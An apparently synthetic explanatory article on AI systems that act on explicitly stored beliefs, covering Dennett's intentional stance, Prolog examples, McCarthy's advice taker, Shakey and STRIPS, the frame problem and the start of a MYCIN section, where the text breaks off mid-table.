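# Systems that act on explicitly stored beliefs, and how they differ from systems that learn

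## What it means to act on explicit beliefs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold information about the world in two broadly different ways. In some systems, people write the information as separate statements, such as "snow is white", and a general procedure uses those statements to work out what to do. This design shaped much of AI research from the 1950s to the 1980s. In other systems, including the chatbots and coding agents of the 2020s, an automatic process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system's output fits a large body of examples, and what the system has learned is spread across those numbers.

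The difference affects how well an engineer can control a system. With explicit beliefs, the engineer may be able to look for a mistaken assumption before it does harm, correct it, and have some idea of what else will change. This requires both that the engineer can read the system's beliefs and that those same beliefs cause its behavior, and either condition can fail.

A belief here is a proposition that a system treats as true, whether or not it is. A proposition is whatever a declarative sentence expresses. Brachman and Levesque (2004), in the textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, set aside the differences between knowing, believing and suspecting because all three involve taking the world to be one way rather than another. An explicit belief is one that the system stores as a separate structure, which people can read as a statement.

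### Talking as if a program had beliefs

People commonly describe machines in terms of belief, often without knowing what is inside them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a predictor who treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Other predictions rely on physics, as when a cook leaves a pot on the burner, or on design, as when someone sets an alarm clock without needing to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

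The intentional stance is often the only practical one to take toward a chess program. Brachman and Levesque compare two explanations of a single move. One is that the program believed its queen was vulnerable but still wanted to attack the rook. The other is that a search to depth four, which scored the resulting positions by a fixed formula, returned the value +7. The second explanation accurately describes how the program works but does not help an opponent choose a reply. The first does help, but it may not correspond to anything in the program, which need not contain a statement that the queen is in danger.

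For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity, and a thermostat sits at the bottom of the same scale as a person. This definition could seem to include everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly like an agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett answered that the stance adds nothing in that case, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do. Brachman and Levesque are more cautious about thermostats. They point out that an electrical account of a thermostat works perfectly well, and that talk of what it "knows" can fool people into thinking the device is more sophisticated than it is.

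Dennett argues that successful prediction confirms a real pattern in a system's behaviour but does not establish that a matching pattern exists inside the system, with a distinct internal state for each belief. This limit is the more important point for anyone who wants to inspect the system. The existence of these internal states is a separate empirical claim, close to what philosophers call propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are separate, have readable content and individually cause behaviour. Dennett expected some loose version of this claim to prove correct for human brains, but he denied that it was obvious and noted that a person can doubt it without doubting that the pattern in behaviour is real.

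Dennett heard a chess programmer say that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to such a statement. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen. For example, a program might consider its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only when no weaker piece has a good enough move. Its scoring formula might also reward aggression, which suits the middle of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program would find no good enough move among the weaker pieces and turn to the queen much too soon. An engineer looking for the faulty belief would find nothing to delete, because the fault comes from the ordering and the formula, and neither contains a rule about bringing the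 queen out early.

### The knowledge representation hypothesis

Builders of systems with explicit beliefs want talk of beliefs to be more than a useful way of describing the system. Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) stated their working assumption, the knowledge representation hypothesis, in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It holds that any intelligent mechanical process will contain parts that outside observers naturally read as statements of what the process knows. It also holds that these parts, whether or not anybody reads them that way, "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge. Smith's example is a process that seems to know that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. If the hypothesis holds, the best explanation of the process will include an ingredient that stands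 for that fact, and that ingredient will have led the process to answer questions about dinosaur habitats in the way that made people credit it with the knowledge.

"Formal" means that the machinery responds to the shape of the symbols and has no access to their meaning. Brachman and Levesque compare this with binary addition. Rules for manipulating digits turn 1011 and 10 into 1101. This gives the correct sum of eleven and two, thirteen, although the rules refer only to digits. On this view, reasoning is the same kind of operation on sentences. A mechanical procedure can take "John loves Mary" and "Mary is coming to the party" and produce "Someone John loves is coming to the party".

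Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing must work this way, from a weak version, that something that knows this way can be built. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one too. Engineers don't need the strong version to be true. Brachman and Levesque in effect turn the hypothesis into a design rule by defining a knowledge-based system as one deliberately built to meet both conditions. John McCarthy's advice taker, proposed in the 1950s, was an early design of this kind. Such a system's explicit beliefs make up its knowledge base, and the general procedure that draws conclusions from them is its inference engine.

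### Two programs that name colours

Brachman and Levesque show what the design rule requires with two short Prolog programs. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules. In these programs, a capital letter such as X stands for anything. The sign `:-` means "if" or, in a line that describes a task, "to do this, do the following". An exclamation mark makes Prolog commit to the current line and ignore later alternatives.

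The first program has four lines.

| Line | In words |
|---|---|
| `printColor(snow) :- !, write("It's white.").` | If the question is about snow, print "It's white." and stop. |
| `printColor(grass) :- !, write("It's green.").` | If it is about grass, print "It's green." and stop. |
| `printColor(sky) :- !, write("It's yellow.").` | If it is about the sky, print "It's yellow." and stop. |
| `printColor(X) :- write("Beats me.").` | If it is about anything else, print "Beats me." |

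The second program separates the task of answering from the facts about colour.

| Line | In words |
|---|---|
| `printColor(X) :- color(X,Y), !, write("It's "), write(Y), write(".").` | To answer about X, establish that X has some colour Y, then print "It's", the colour and a full stop. |
| `printColor(X) :- write("Beats me.").` | If that fails, print "Beats me." |
| `color(snow,white).` | Snow is white. |
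| `color(sky,yellow).` | The sky is yellow. |
| `color(X,Y) :- madeof(X,Z), color(Z,Y).` | A thing has colour Y if it is made of something that has colour Y. |
| `madeof(grass,vegetation).` | Grass is made of vegetation. |
| `color(vegetation,green).` | Vegetation is green. |

The last five lines are the knowledge base, and Prolog itself is the inference engine. When asked the colour of grass, Prolog finds no line that gives it directly. It then tries the rule about what things are made of, finds that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green, and prints "It's green."

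Brachman and Levesque describe the two programs as identical in behaviour. This is true for snow, grass and sky, but when asked about vegetation, the first program prints "Beats me." and the second prints "It's green." From the intentional stance, both believe that snow is white and, wrongly, that the sky is yellow.

The mistake about the sky is equally easy to correct in both programs, since changing "yellow" to "blue" in a single line fixes it. Removing the line that mentions snow also has the same effect, as both then print "Beats me." The lines of the first program therefore do cause its behaviour, but they lack the right content. The line about snow is an instruction about what to print, and Brachman and Levesque allow at most that it might express a belief about what should be printed.

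The difference shows when someone changes a fact that has consequences. If a drought turns the vegetation brown, a programmer can change the second program's answer about grass by editing its last line, even though that line does not contain the word "grass". The first program has no line about vegetation to edit. The programs also differ when there is a new task, such as listing all white things. A programmer can run the query `color(X,white)` on the second program without changing it, and Prolog will return snow. A query for green things returns grass as well as vegetation. In the first program, the word "white" occurs only inside text to be printed, so the programmer would have to supply the facts again in a form that the new task could use.

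For Cummins, the underlying distinction is between executing a rule and representing it. A chess program with an instruction to bring out the queen early in the game would act as if it believed in early queen moves. Cummins doesn't call this a belief, just as he wouldn't say a rubber band believes it should stretch when pulled. He requires a belief at least to be represented in the system while it runs, to be available as a premise in reasoning, and to be open to assessment against evidence. The facts in the second colour program meet the first two requirements, but nothing in so small a program weighs evidence, so even this textbook case falls short of Cummins's standard. Many larger knowledge-based systems would also fall short if people supply their statements and the systems never test them.

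### Acting on what the stored beliefs entail

The second program derives the fact that grass is green, which is not written in any of its lines. Brachman and Levesque use a medical example to show why this matters. A knowledge base contains two statements: patient x is allergic to medication m, and anyone allergic to m is also allergic to medication m′. A doctor wants to know whether it is safe to prescribe m′ to patient x. A search for "patient x is allergic to m′" finds nothing, so a program that acted only on stored statements would raise no objection. But the two statements together imply that the patient is allergic to m′, and the program ought to act on that conclusion.

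A set of statements entails another statement if that statement is true in every possible state of the world where all the statements in the set are true. Logicians write KB ⊨ α when a knowledge base KB entails a statement α. An entailed belief is one that a system does not store but that its stored beliefs entail.

It can take several steps of reasoning to get from stored beliefs to the beliefs they entail. In the lecture slides that accompany their book, Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe a stack of three blocks. The top block is green, the bottom one is not, and the knowledge base doesn't record the colour of the middle one. It still follows that a green block is directly on top of a block that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it rests on the bottom block, which isn't. If the middle block is not green, the green top block rests on it. The knowledge base entails that there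 is such a pair without entailing which two blocks form it.

Brachman and Levesque think the right starting point is a knowledge-based system that believes everything its knowledge base entails and nothing else, but they give reasons to depart from it. First, for the kinds of knowledge base they have in mind, a procedure that always answers reasonably fast will sometimes miss an entailment or return a wrong answer. Second, if two stored statements contradict each other, no possible world makes the whole knowledge base true, so by the definition of entailment it entails every statement. A system that acted on all its entailments would then have grounds for doing anything. Third, some sensible guesses are not entailed. Someone who hears only that Tweety is a bird will reasonably suppose that Tweety flies, though Tweety might be an ostrich.

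Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, distinguished the knowledge level of a system from its symbol level. At the knowledge level, an analyst asks what the system's statements mean and entail, while at the symbol level, the analyst asks about data structures, procedures and running time. The distinction matters in practice because a person may read a knowledge base correctly, deduce what the system ought to conclude, and still predict its behaviour wrongly if the inference engine never reaches that conclusion.

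### What separate beliefs offer, and what they cost

People normally leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, but they stay if they believe that someone is testing it. They do so whether the belief came from a notice, a colleague or a memory of last Tuesday's test. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called such behaviour cognitively penetrable, meaning that it depends on what the person currently believes. Blinking is not cognitively penetrable, because people blink at an approaching object even when they are certain that it will stop short of the eye. Brachman and Levesque take cognitive penetrability as the hallmark of a knowledge-based system, which is designed so that it can be given a fact about its world and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

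They claim four practical advantages for such systems. First, their behaviour can be explained by their beliefs. The second colour program calls grass green because grass is made of vegetation and vegetation is green, and removing either fact would change the answer. Second, changing the statement about the sky corrects every routine that uses it, though the example has only one such routine and so doesn't show this advantage. Third, existing tasks can use new facts. Once someone adds that canaries are yellow, any task that involves colour can use that fact. Fourth, new tasks can use old facts, as the list of white things did.

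Acting on explicit beliefs usually makes a system slower, because looking up facts and reasoning with them takes time while the system runs. A programmer can always take a fact out of the knowledge base and build it into each procedure that needs it, as in the first colour program. Brachman and Levesque concede in the slides that this "almost always achieves better performance". In Cummins's example from appliance repair, a novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and works out from this that the plug should be checked. An expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug" and skips the reasoning. The expert's rule is quicker but serves only one purpose, whereas the novice's belief would also help someone who wanted to keep the appliance off.

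The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this observation to argue against the whole approach. He argued that novices reason from stated facts while experts recognise a situation and react, so a system that reasons from stated facts imitates the wrong people. Brachman and Levesque admit that they have no definitive answer, but they suspect that explicit beliefs are useful when nobody can list the tasks in advance. For example, a reader who learns that about half of Peru's population lives in the Andes does not know how the fact will be used, and so cannot build it into the routines that will later use it. This seems right, but it does not show that the fact has to be stored as a readable sentence, since some other kind of storage might also serve many uses.

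### Systems that learn

In 2004 Brachman and Levesque described connectionism, the approach of computing with artificial neural networks, as perhaps the most serious challenge to the knowledge representation hypothesis. A neural network is a large calculation made up of simple units called artificial neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights determine what the network does with a given input.

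A training program sets the network's weights, so people do not choose them one by one. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from weights set in this way.

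A language model is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "snow is", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to work from, and it may contain a question, a set of rules or an entire document. It affects the model's answer but doesn't change the weights.

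A language model can answer that snow is white, so from the intentional stance it believes that snow is white. But nobody wrote this belief into the model, and the model contains no list of statements. Information that a trained network can use, but that is spread across its numerical parameters in this way, is called knowledge in the weights.

Writers often call the knowledge in a trained network's weights "implicit", but logicians use that word for something else. Brachman and Levesque define implicit knowledge as everything the knowledge base entails. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, follows Dennett in distinguishing implicit from tacit representation. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A pocket calculator neither stores the rules of arithmetic nor deduces them from anything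 it stores. It adds correctly because engineers built its circuits to add, which Dennett called "tacit" representation. Knowledge in the weights resembles the calculator's, except that it comes from training instead of an engineer's design.

Implicit beliefs entailed by stored statements can be traced to those statements, unlike the implicit knowledge in a network's weights. For example, anyone can find the statements behind the belief that grass is green, and removing one of them removes the belief unless something else supports it. The weights hold no such record, so to learn what a network treats as true, people have to question it and judge from its behaviour, or measure its internal activity and work out what the measurements mean. These two methods can disagree, so a claim that a learned system "believes" something is incomplete unless it is clear which method the claim rests on.

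### Three questions to ask of any system

Smith's two conditions and the drought example yield three questions that apply equally to a list of statements and to a network of weights.

In the second colour program, people can find the belief "the sky is yellow" by reading it, but they have to run the inference engine to find "grass is green".

A belief that people can read in a program doesn't necessarily cause the program's behaviour. Suppose a Prolog program prints "It's yellow" when asked the colour of the sky. Prolog ignores anything on a line after a percent sign, so if a programmer added the comment `% the sky is blue`, readers would understand it but the program would still print "It's yellow." We can test whether a supposed belief causes the behaviour by changing it and watching what the system does.

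When someone changes an explicit belief, ideally everything that depended on it changes and nothing else does. If the change doesn't spread far enough, the system keeps acting on conclusions that have lost their support. For example, a system that inferred that grass is green from a belief that vegetation is green might still believe it after the vegetation belief is changed to brown. A change that spreads too far alters beliefs that nobody meant to change.

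## The advice taker and the robot Shakey: deducing what to do

John McCarthy presented a design for a program called the advice taker at a conference in England in November 1958, but he never built it as described. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) set the aim that the program's behaviour should be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The person making the statements would need to know little or nothing about how the program worked or what information it already held. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people told it and what it already knew.

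Programs that learned from experience already existed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position, but McCarthy pointed out that it could improve only in ways its programmer had anticipated and could not discover an abstract principle of play. McCarthy also considered networks of artificial neurons, which can in theory produce any behaviour. He objected mainly that a small change in behaviour, of the kind a person could describe in a sentence, has no simple counterpart inside such a network. He concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

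Programmers instruct computers mostly in imperative sentences, which give orders, while people instruct each other mostly in declarative sentences, which describe the situation, and add a few imperatives to say what they want. McCarthy granted that a machine carries out orders faster, because the procedure is already laid out, and that orders don't require it to have any information beforehand. But descriptions can draw on what the listener already knows, and nobody needs to spell out their logical consequences. Their order also matters less, which allows afterthoughts. Someone who has explained how to get to the airport can add at the end that the car is at the garage, whereas a programmer has to insert an extra order at the right point in the sequence.

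### From a want to an order

In McCarthy's example, a person is sitting at a desk at home, their car is also at home, and they want to go to the airport. The advice taker was to work out what to do from sixteen premises. The table lists the premises that concern this problem. Commas mean "and", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right".

| Premise | In words |
|---|---|
| `at(I, desk)` | The person is at the desk. |
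| `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)` | The desk and the car are at home. |
| `at(home, county)`, `at(airport, county)` | Home and the airport are in the county. |
| `at(x,y), at(y,z) → at(x,z)` | Whatever is at a place is also at any larger place that contains it. |
| `walkable(home)`, `drivable(county)` | People can walk around the home and drive around the county. |
| `walkable(r), at(p,r), at(q,r), at(I,p) → can(go(p,q,walking))` | A person at p can walk to q if both are in the same walkable area r. |
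| `drivable(r), at(p,r), at(q,r), at(car,p), at(I,car) → can(go(p,q,driving))` | A person in the car can drive from p to q if the car is at p and both places are in the same drivable area r. |
| `did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y)` | Someone who has gone from x to y is at y. |
| `want(at(I, airport))` | The person wants to be at the airport. |

The other three premises apply to almost any problem. One says that if a situation makes an action possible, and the action has a certain result, then the action can achieve that result from that situation. McCarthy wrote this relation as `canachult`. Another joins two such actions into a short program, written `prog(y,z)`, which means "do y, then z". The last premise is:

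`x, canachult(x, prog(y,z), w), want(w) → do(y)`

In words, if x is the case, and doing y and then z from there would bring about w, and the person wants w, then do y.

The deduction takes eight steps. The desk and the car are both at home, so a person at the desk can walk to the car. Home and the airport are both in the county, so a person in the car can drive from one to the other. The next two steps establish that the walk puts the person at the car and the drive puts the person at the airport. The fifth and sixth combine each possible action with its result, and the seventh joins them into a program that leads from the desk to the airport. Since the person is at the desk and wants to be at the airport, the last premise yields `do(go(desk, car, walking))`.

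This last premise connects belief to action, because it is the only one of the sixteen whose conclusion is an order. The order is still a sentence in the computer's memory, and no rule of logic makes a machine carry out a sentence. McCarthy therefore gave the program a fixed routine that carries out any conclusion in the form of an order. An engineer could change the premises by making statements, but the routine was part of the program.

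The premises would meet both of Smith's conditions in the knowledge representation hypothesis, since people can read them and they would cause the walk. If someone replaced `at(car, home)` with `at(car, airport)`, for example, the program could no longer deduce that the person can walk to the car or drive from home, so it would not issue the order to walk.

### Choosing the facts and the plan

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In the printed *Discussion of the Paper* (Bar-Hillel, Selfridge and McCarthy, 1958), he asked whether calling a taxi might not be cheaper, and doubted that "Walk from your desk to your car!" could follow from the premises by sound deduction. McCarthy replied that he intended the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. He said he had offered the example as a way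 of thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem.

The taxi is still a problem for the design. If someone told the program about taxis, the last premise could produce a second order, to call one, and no premise would help the program choose between the two. Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues explain the problem in *Getting to the Airport*, a study of the example written about forty years later. Deducing a plan presupposes that only one plan will work, just as nobody can deduce that x is 5 from an equation that has other solutions. Later planning programs instead search for a plan and check that it would reach the goal.

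Bar-Hillel's main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory has to find the few relevant ones before it can deduce anything, and he did not think any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy had already ruled out applying deduction to everything the program knew, because it would take too long. He tentatively proposed filing statements under the goals they served. The program would look first under "wanting to be at the airport", then under "wanting to be somewhere", where it would find the rules about walking and driving. It would then look under "wanting something", where it would find the three general premises. McCarthy expected that any intelligence in the program would lie in the procedures that chose the premises.

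Someone inspecting such a system may therefore read a relevant stored belief that has no effect because the search did not fetch it. Lifschitz and colleagues repaired most of the other faults in the example and showed how a program could generate the two-step plan. But they chose the premises by hand, and conceded that AI researchers had little more to say about relevance than they had at the time of the conference.

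### A robot with 170 beliefs

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey, a robot that acted on stored statements in real rooms. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors that the team called cat-whiskers. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them. A separate computer controlled it by radio.

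The first version of Shakey kept two models of its surroundings, a grid map and a list of logical statements. The second, finished in 1971, kept only the statements. *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, lists all 170 statements that the robot started with in one set of experiments. `INROOM(BOX2,RCLK)` placed a box in the room with the clock on the wall, `PUSHABLE(BOX2)` recorded that the robot could push it, and other statements gave the positions of walls and the state of the camera. These statements were the robot's knowledge base, and its inference engine was a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a given statement.

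Sensing changed the list. `AT(ROBOT,7,5)` gave the robot's position in feet, and `DAT(ROBOT,0.1,0.1)` gave the probable error. Every movement increased the error estimate. Once it passed a set limit, a program took a picture of a nearby landmark such as a doorjamb, calculated where the robot was, corrected the position and reset the error. The list also affected when the robot used its camera. It marked the contents of every room as known except for one "mystery room", so the robot took pictures to check for obstacles when it crossed that room. If someone had wrongly marked the mystery room as known, nothing on the list would have led the robot to take those pictures.

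When the robot moved, other beliefs could become out of date, such as the belief that it was next to a certain box. In the team's method, which Nilsson reprints, each action routine had to update only a basic set of statements, including the robot's position. Every other statement carried a record of the basic statements it depended on. When a program fetched one of these dependent statements, the system checked whether its basic statements were still on the list and deleted it if any were gone. This early form of belief revision withdrew beliefs that had lost their support but did not work out what should replace them.

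### Planning a push

A planning program called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) worked out which actions would reach a goal. It described each action with an operator, which had three parts. The precondition states what must be true before the action, the delete list contains the statements to remove afterwards, and the add list contains the statements to put in. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives this operator for pushing an object b through a door d from room r1 into room r2, where the dollar sign stands for any value.

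| Part of `PUSHTHRU(b,d,r1,r2)` | Statements | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | `INROOM(b,r1)`, `INROOM(ROBOT,r1)`, `CONNECTS(d,r1,r2)` | The object and the robot are both in r1, and door d leads from r1 to r2. |
| Delete list | `INROOM(ROBOT,$)`, `INROOM(b,$)` | Remove whatever the model states about which room each is in. |
| Add list | `INROOM(ROBOT,r2)`, `INROOM(b,r2)` | Put both in r2. |

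In one STRIPS example, the robot is in room R1, a box is in the adjacent room R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal. It first tries to prove the goal from the current model and fails, but the proof could continue if the model contained `INROOM(BOX1,R1)`. It looks for an operator that adds such a statement and finds `PUSHTHRU`. It then tries to prove the precondition of `PUSHTHRU`, but fails again because the robot is not in R2 with the box. A second operator, `GOTHRU`, takes the robot through a door, and its precondition is already true. STRIPS applies `GOTHRU` to the model, then `PUSHTHRU`, and can now prove the goal.

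| At the start | After `GOTHRU(D1,R1,R2)` | After `PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1)` |
|---|---|---|
| `INROOM(ROBOT,R1)` | `INROOM(ROBOT,R2)` | `INROOM(ROBOT,R1)` |
| `INROOM(BOX1,R2)` | `INROOM(BOX1,R2)` | `INROOM(BOX1,R1)` |
| `BOX(BOX1)` | `BOX(BOX1)` | `BOX(BOX1)` |
| `CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2)` | `CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2)` | `CONNECTS(D1,R1,R2)` |
| `CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3)` | `CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3)` | `CONNECTS(D2,R2,R3)` |

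The push depends on an entailed belief. Its precondition requires a door that leads from R2 to R1, but the model lists D1 only as leading from R1 to R2. The model also contains a general statement, which neither action changes, that any door connecting one room to another also connects them in reverse. From these two statements, the theorem prover deduces that D1 leads from R2 to R1. If an engineer removed the general statement, the robot could still enter R2, but STRIPS would no longer find a way to push the box back.

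STRIPS relies less on logic than the advice taker does. It uses logic to find out what is true in one state of the world at a time, and it gets from one state to the next by removing and adding lines in its description of the world. It produces a list of actions for another program to carry out, and never deduces an order to act.

### Checking beliefs during the action

That other program, PLANEX, supervised the robot while it carried out the plan. For each point in the plan, a table listed the statements that had to be true for the remaining actions to succeed. To start the box plan from the beginning, the robot had to be in R1 and the box in R2. To start from the push, both had to be in R2. After each action, PLANEX searched for the latest point whose conditions all held and continued from there. If the robot had failed to get through the door, and the model recorded this, PLANEX would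 send it through again. If the robot was further along than expected, PLANEX would skip the actions it no longer needed. If no point had all its conditions met, PLANEX called STRIPS to make a new plan.

PLANEX compared its table with the model, so it could detect a change in the room only after a sensor had recorded it in the model. If someone took the box out of R2 without a sensor detecting it, the statement `INROOM(BOX1,R2)` would remain in the model and the check would pass. The table did keep the checks short, because it left out every statement that the rest of the plan did not need.

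Raphael and colleagues designed an experiment to show the robot recovering from a surprise, and Nilsson reports that the team later ran and filmed it. The robot's task was to block a door of the clock room with a certain box. It would cross the mystery room on its way, and an experimenter would put an unknown box in front of the door it needed. The vision program would find the obstacle, work out its size and position, name it BOX3 and add it to the model, along with the statement that it blocked the door. The program would also assume, without evidence, that the robot could push the new box.

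STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with blanks in place of particular rooms and doors. PLANEX could therefore fill in the blanks differently and reroute the robot through another room without a new plan. For a second task, the team asked the robot to clear the door that BOX3 was blocking. STRIPS reused the first four actions of the old plan, again with different rooms, and added one to move the box.

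Planning was slow. Fikes and colleagues timed STRIPS on five problems that involved pushing boxes together and moving between rooms. Without stored plans, it took between 3 and 14 minutes to solve each of the first four, with plans of four to seven actions, and it failed on the fifth. With stored plans, the time for the hardest of the first four fell from about 14 minutes to under 5, and STRIPS solved the fifth with an eleven-action plan in just over 9 minutes. Some of these plans were only worked out on the computer, because they included opening doors, which the robot could not do.

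The team had also made the rooms easy for the robot to see. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective with contributions from two of the robot's builders, describes half a dozen rooms with large geometric blocks in them. The builders painted the blocks so that the camera could pick out their edges, and used dark baseboards to help the robot correct its position. Nilsson records that the program that checked for a clear path still sometimes registered the texture of the floor tiles as an obstacle. Feigenbaum thought that the robot had probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

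### What an action leaves unchanged

To deduce that the person can drive away from home, the program in the airport example uses the premise `at(car, home)`, which describes the car before the person walks to it. Lifschitz and colleagues ask what lets the program conclude that the car has not moved in the meantime. The premises also leave out the fact that a person who has reached the car is no longer at the desk. If `at(I, desk)` stayed in memory, the last premise would lead the program to keep ordering the same walk.

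McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. It arises when logic has to describe a changing world and each statement holds only in a particular situation. Suppose the box is in R2 and the robot then goes through the door. One axiom implies that the robot is in R2 in the new situation. It does not follow that the box is still there, because the axioms so far allow boxes to change rooms whenever a robot enters. Someone has to add an axiom that going through a door leaves boxes where they are, another that it leaves the doors where they are, and so on. McCarthy and Hayes observed that n actions and m kinds of changeable fact might require m times n such axioms. The box example has two actions and three kinds of statement, which makes six combinations. Shakey's full model had eight operators and about thirty kinds of statement, which makes roughly 240,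 and in most of them nothing changes.

STRIPS avoids these axioms by assuming that an action changes only what its operator lists. Every statement not on the delete list carries over, as in the last three rows of the box table. This saves work for the people who write the operators and for the theorem prover, which does not have to prove after every action that the walls have not moved.

The assumption holds only if the lists include every change. If there were a lamp on the box, `PUSHTHRU` would move the box to R1 in the model but leave the lamp in R2. Whoever writes the operator has to foresee such side effects. Shakey's operator for blocking a door with a box already needed six deletions, three of them because the robot and the box might no longer be next to the things they had been next to. The airport example is harder, since a traveller who arrives somewhere is also in every region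 that contains the place and has left every region that doesn't.

Generalizing a plan could also make its lists wrong. Raphael and colleagues found that if STRIPS stored a plan for pushing two boxes to two places, and later filled the blanks for both boxes with the same box, its model would put that box in two places at once. They fixed this by attaching a condition to the first position, so that it stayed in the model after the second push only if the boxes were different.

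Delete lists also cover only changes the robot itself makes. If a person walks in and moves a box, the robot has to look again to detect the change.

STRIPS is also harder to inspect because the belief that things normally stay where they are affects every plan, yet is not one of the 170 statements. In Cummins's terms, STRIPS executes that rule without representing it, so an engineer cannot find it in the model or make an exception to it there. Later researchers made the rule explicit. Lifschitz and colleagues include it in their version of the airport problem as a "commonsense law of inertia", under which a fact tends to remain as it was unless something causes it to change. This requires a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Ordinary deduction does not allow that, because adding a premise never removes anything that already followed.

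### Acting without a central model

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the central model itself was the mistake. A robot like Shakey turns its sensor readings into a description of the world, reasons about the description, and only then moves. Brooks held that producing the description is the hard part of intelligence, and that AI researchers had mostly done it themselves by deciding in advance which few facts mattered. Shakey's painted blocks and plain floors partly support this criticism. Brooks proposed that a robot should use the world itself as its model, sensing again whenever it needs to know something.

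He built robots out of layers, each of which connected sensing directly to action. A low layer might steer away from obstacles while a higher one made the robot explore, and no layer used a shared list of facts. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks in ordinary offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between the fingers, and no other part of the robot had to signal that a can was there. The frame problem hardly arises for such a machine, because it has no long list of statements to keep up to date.

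Defenders of central models can answer that Shakey could react too. Kuipers and colleagues explain that its routines for actions such as going through a door ran in a loop, repeatedly testing the situation and doing the first thing that applied. If the robot ran into something immovable, it backed away six inches, whatever the plan was. Later designs, such as the Procedural Reasoning System, went further in combining explicit beliefs with quick reactions. The computers of the time also caused some of the slowness. These replies don't address Brooks's point about perception, which remained the weakest part of the robot.

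The philosopher David Kirsh replied differently in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He accepted that much skilled activity needs no model, but argued that some tasks, such as planning for a future event or following advice, depend on things the senses cannot currently supply. Shakey's second task was like this. The robot was in the clock room and the box was on the far side of the door, so it had to rely on what it had recorded earlier. A robot that responded only to what it could sense at that moment would have had no reason to go through another room to reach the box.

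But a robot can remember places without storing a list of sentences. Maja Matarić, working in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Toto that stored landmarks as it explored and could find its way back to them. Its map was made up of many small processes, each of which represented one landmark and helped steer the robot. The need to remember is therefore a reason to give a robot some kind of model, but that model doesn't have to consist of statements. McCarthy's original aim is a stronger reason to use statements. A person could tell the advice taker that the car was at the garage, whereas Herbert had no way to store such a sentence.

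## MYCIN: a medical adviser that could say why

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University applied McCarthy's aim to medicine by building MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with meningitis or bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the bacteria, so the program had to work from incomplete and uncertain evidence. MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that solves specialist problems using knowledge supplied by human experts. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), cites the advice taker as a precedent. The group wanted an expert to be able to change the program's behavior by stating a new rule, without reprogramming it.

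### From a goal to a question

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules, which stayed the same from patient to patient. The facts about each patient came from the doctor's answers and from conclusions the inference engine had already drawn. This is one of the rules.

| Part of `RULE037` | In words |
|---|---|
| If | The organism is gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a certain violet dye, |
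| and | it is shaped like a rod, |
| and | it can grow with or without oxygen, |
| and | the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, |
| then | there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. |
| Also | There is weakly suggestive evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. |

The engine used the rules by backward chaining. It started from something it needed to establish, found the rules that could establish it, and then tried to establish each of their conditions in the same way. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) follows one consultation in which this process led to a question for the doctor.

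| What MYCIN needs to establish | How it proceeds |
|---|---|
| The best treatment | `RULE092` requires it to find out first which organisms need treatment. |
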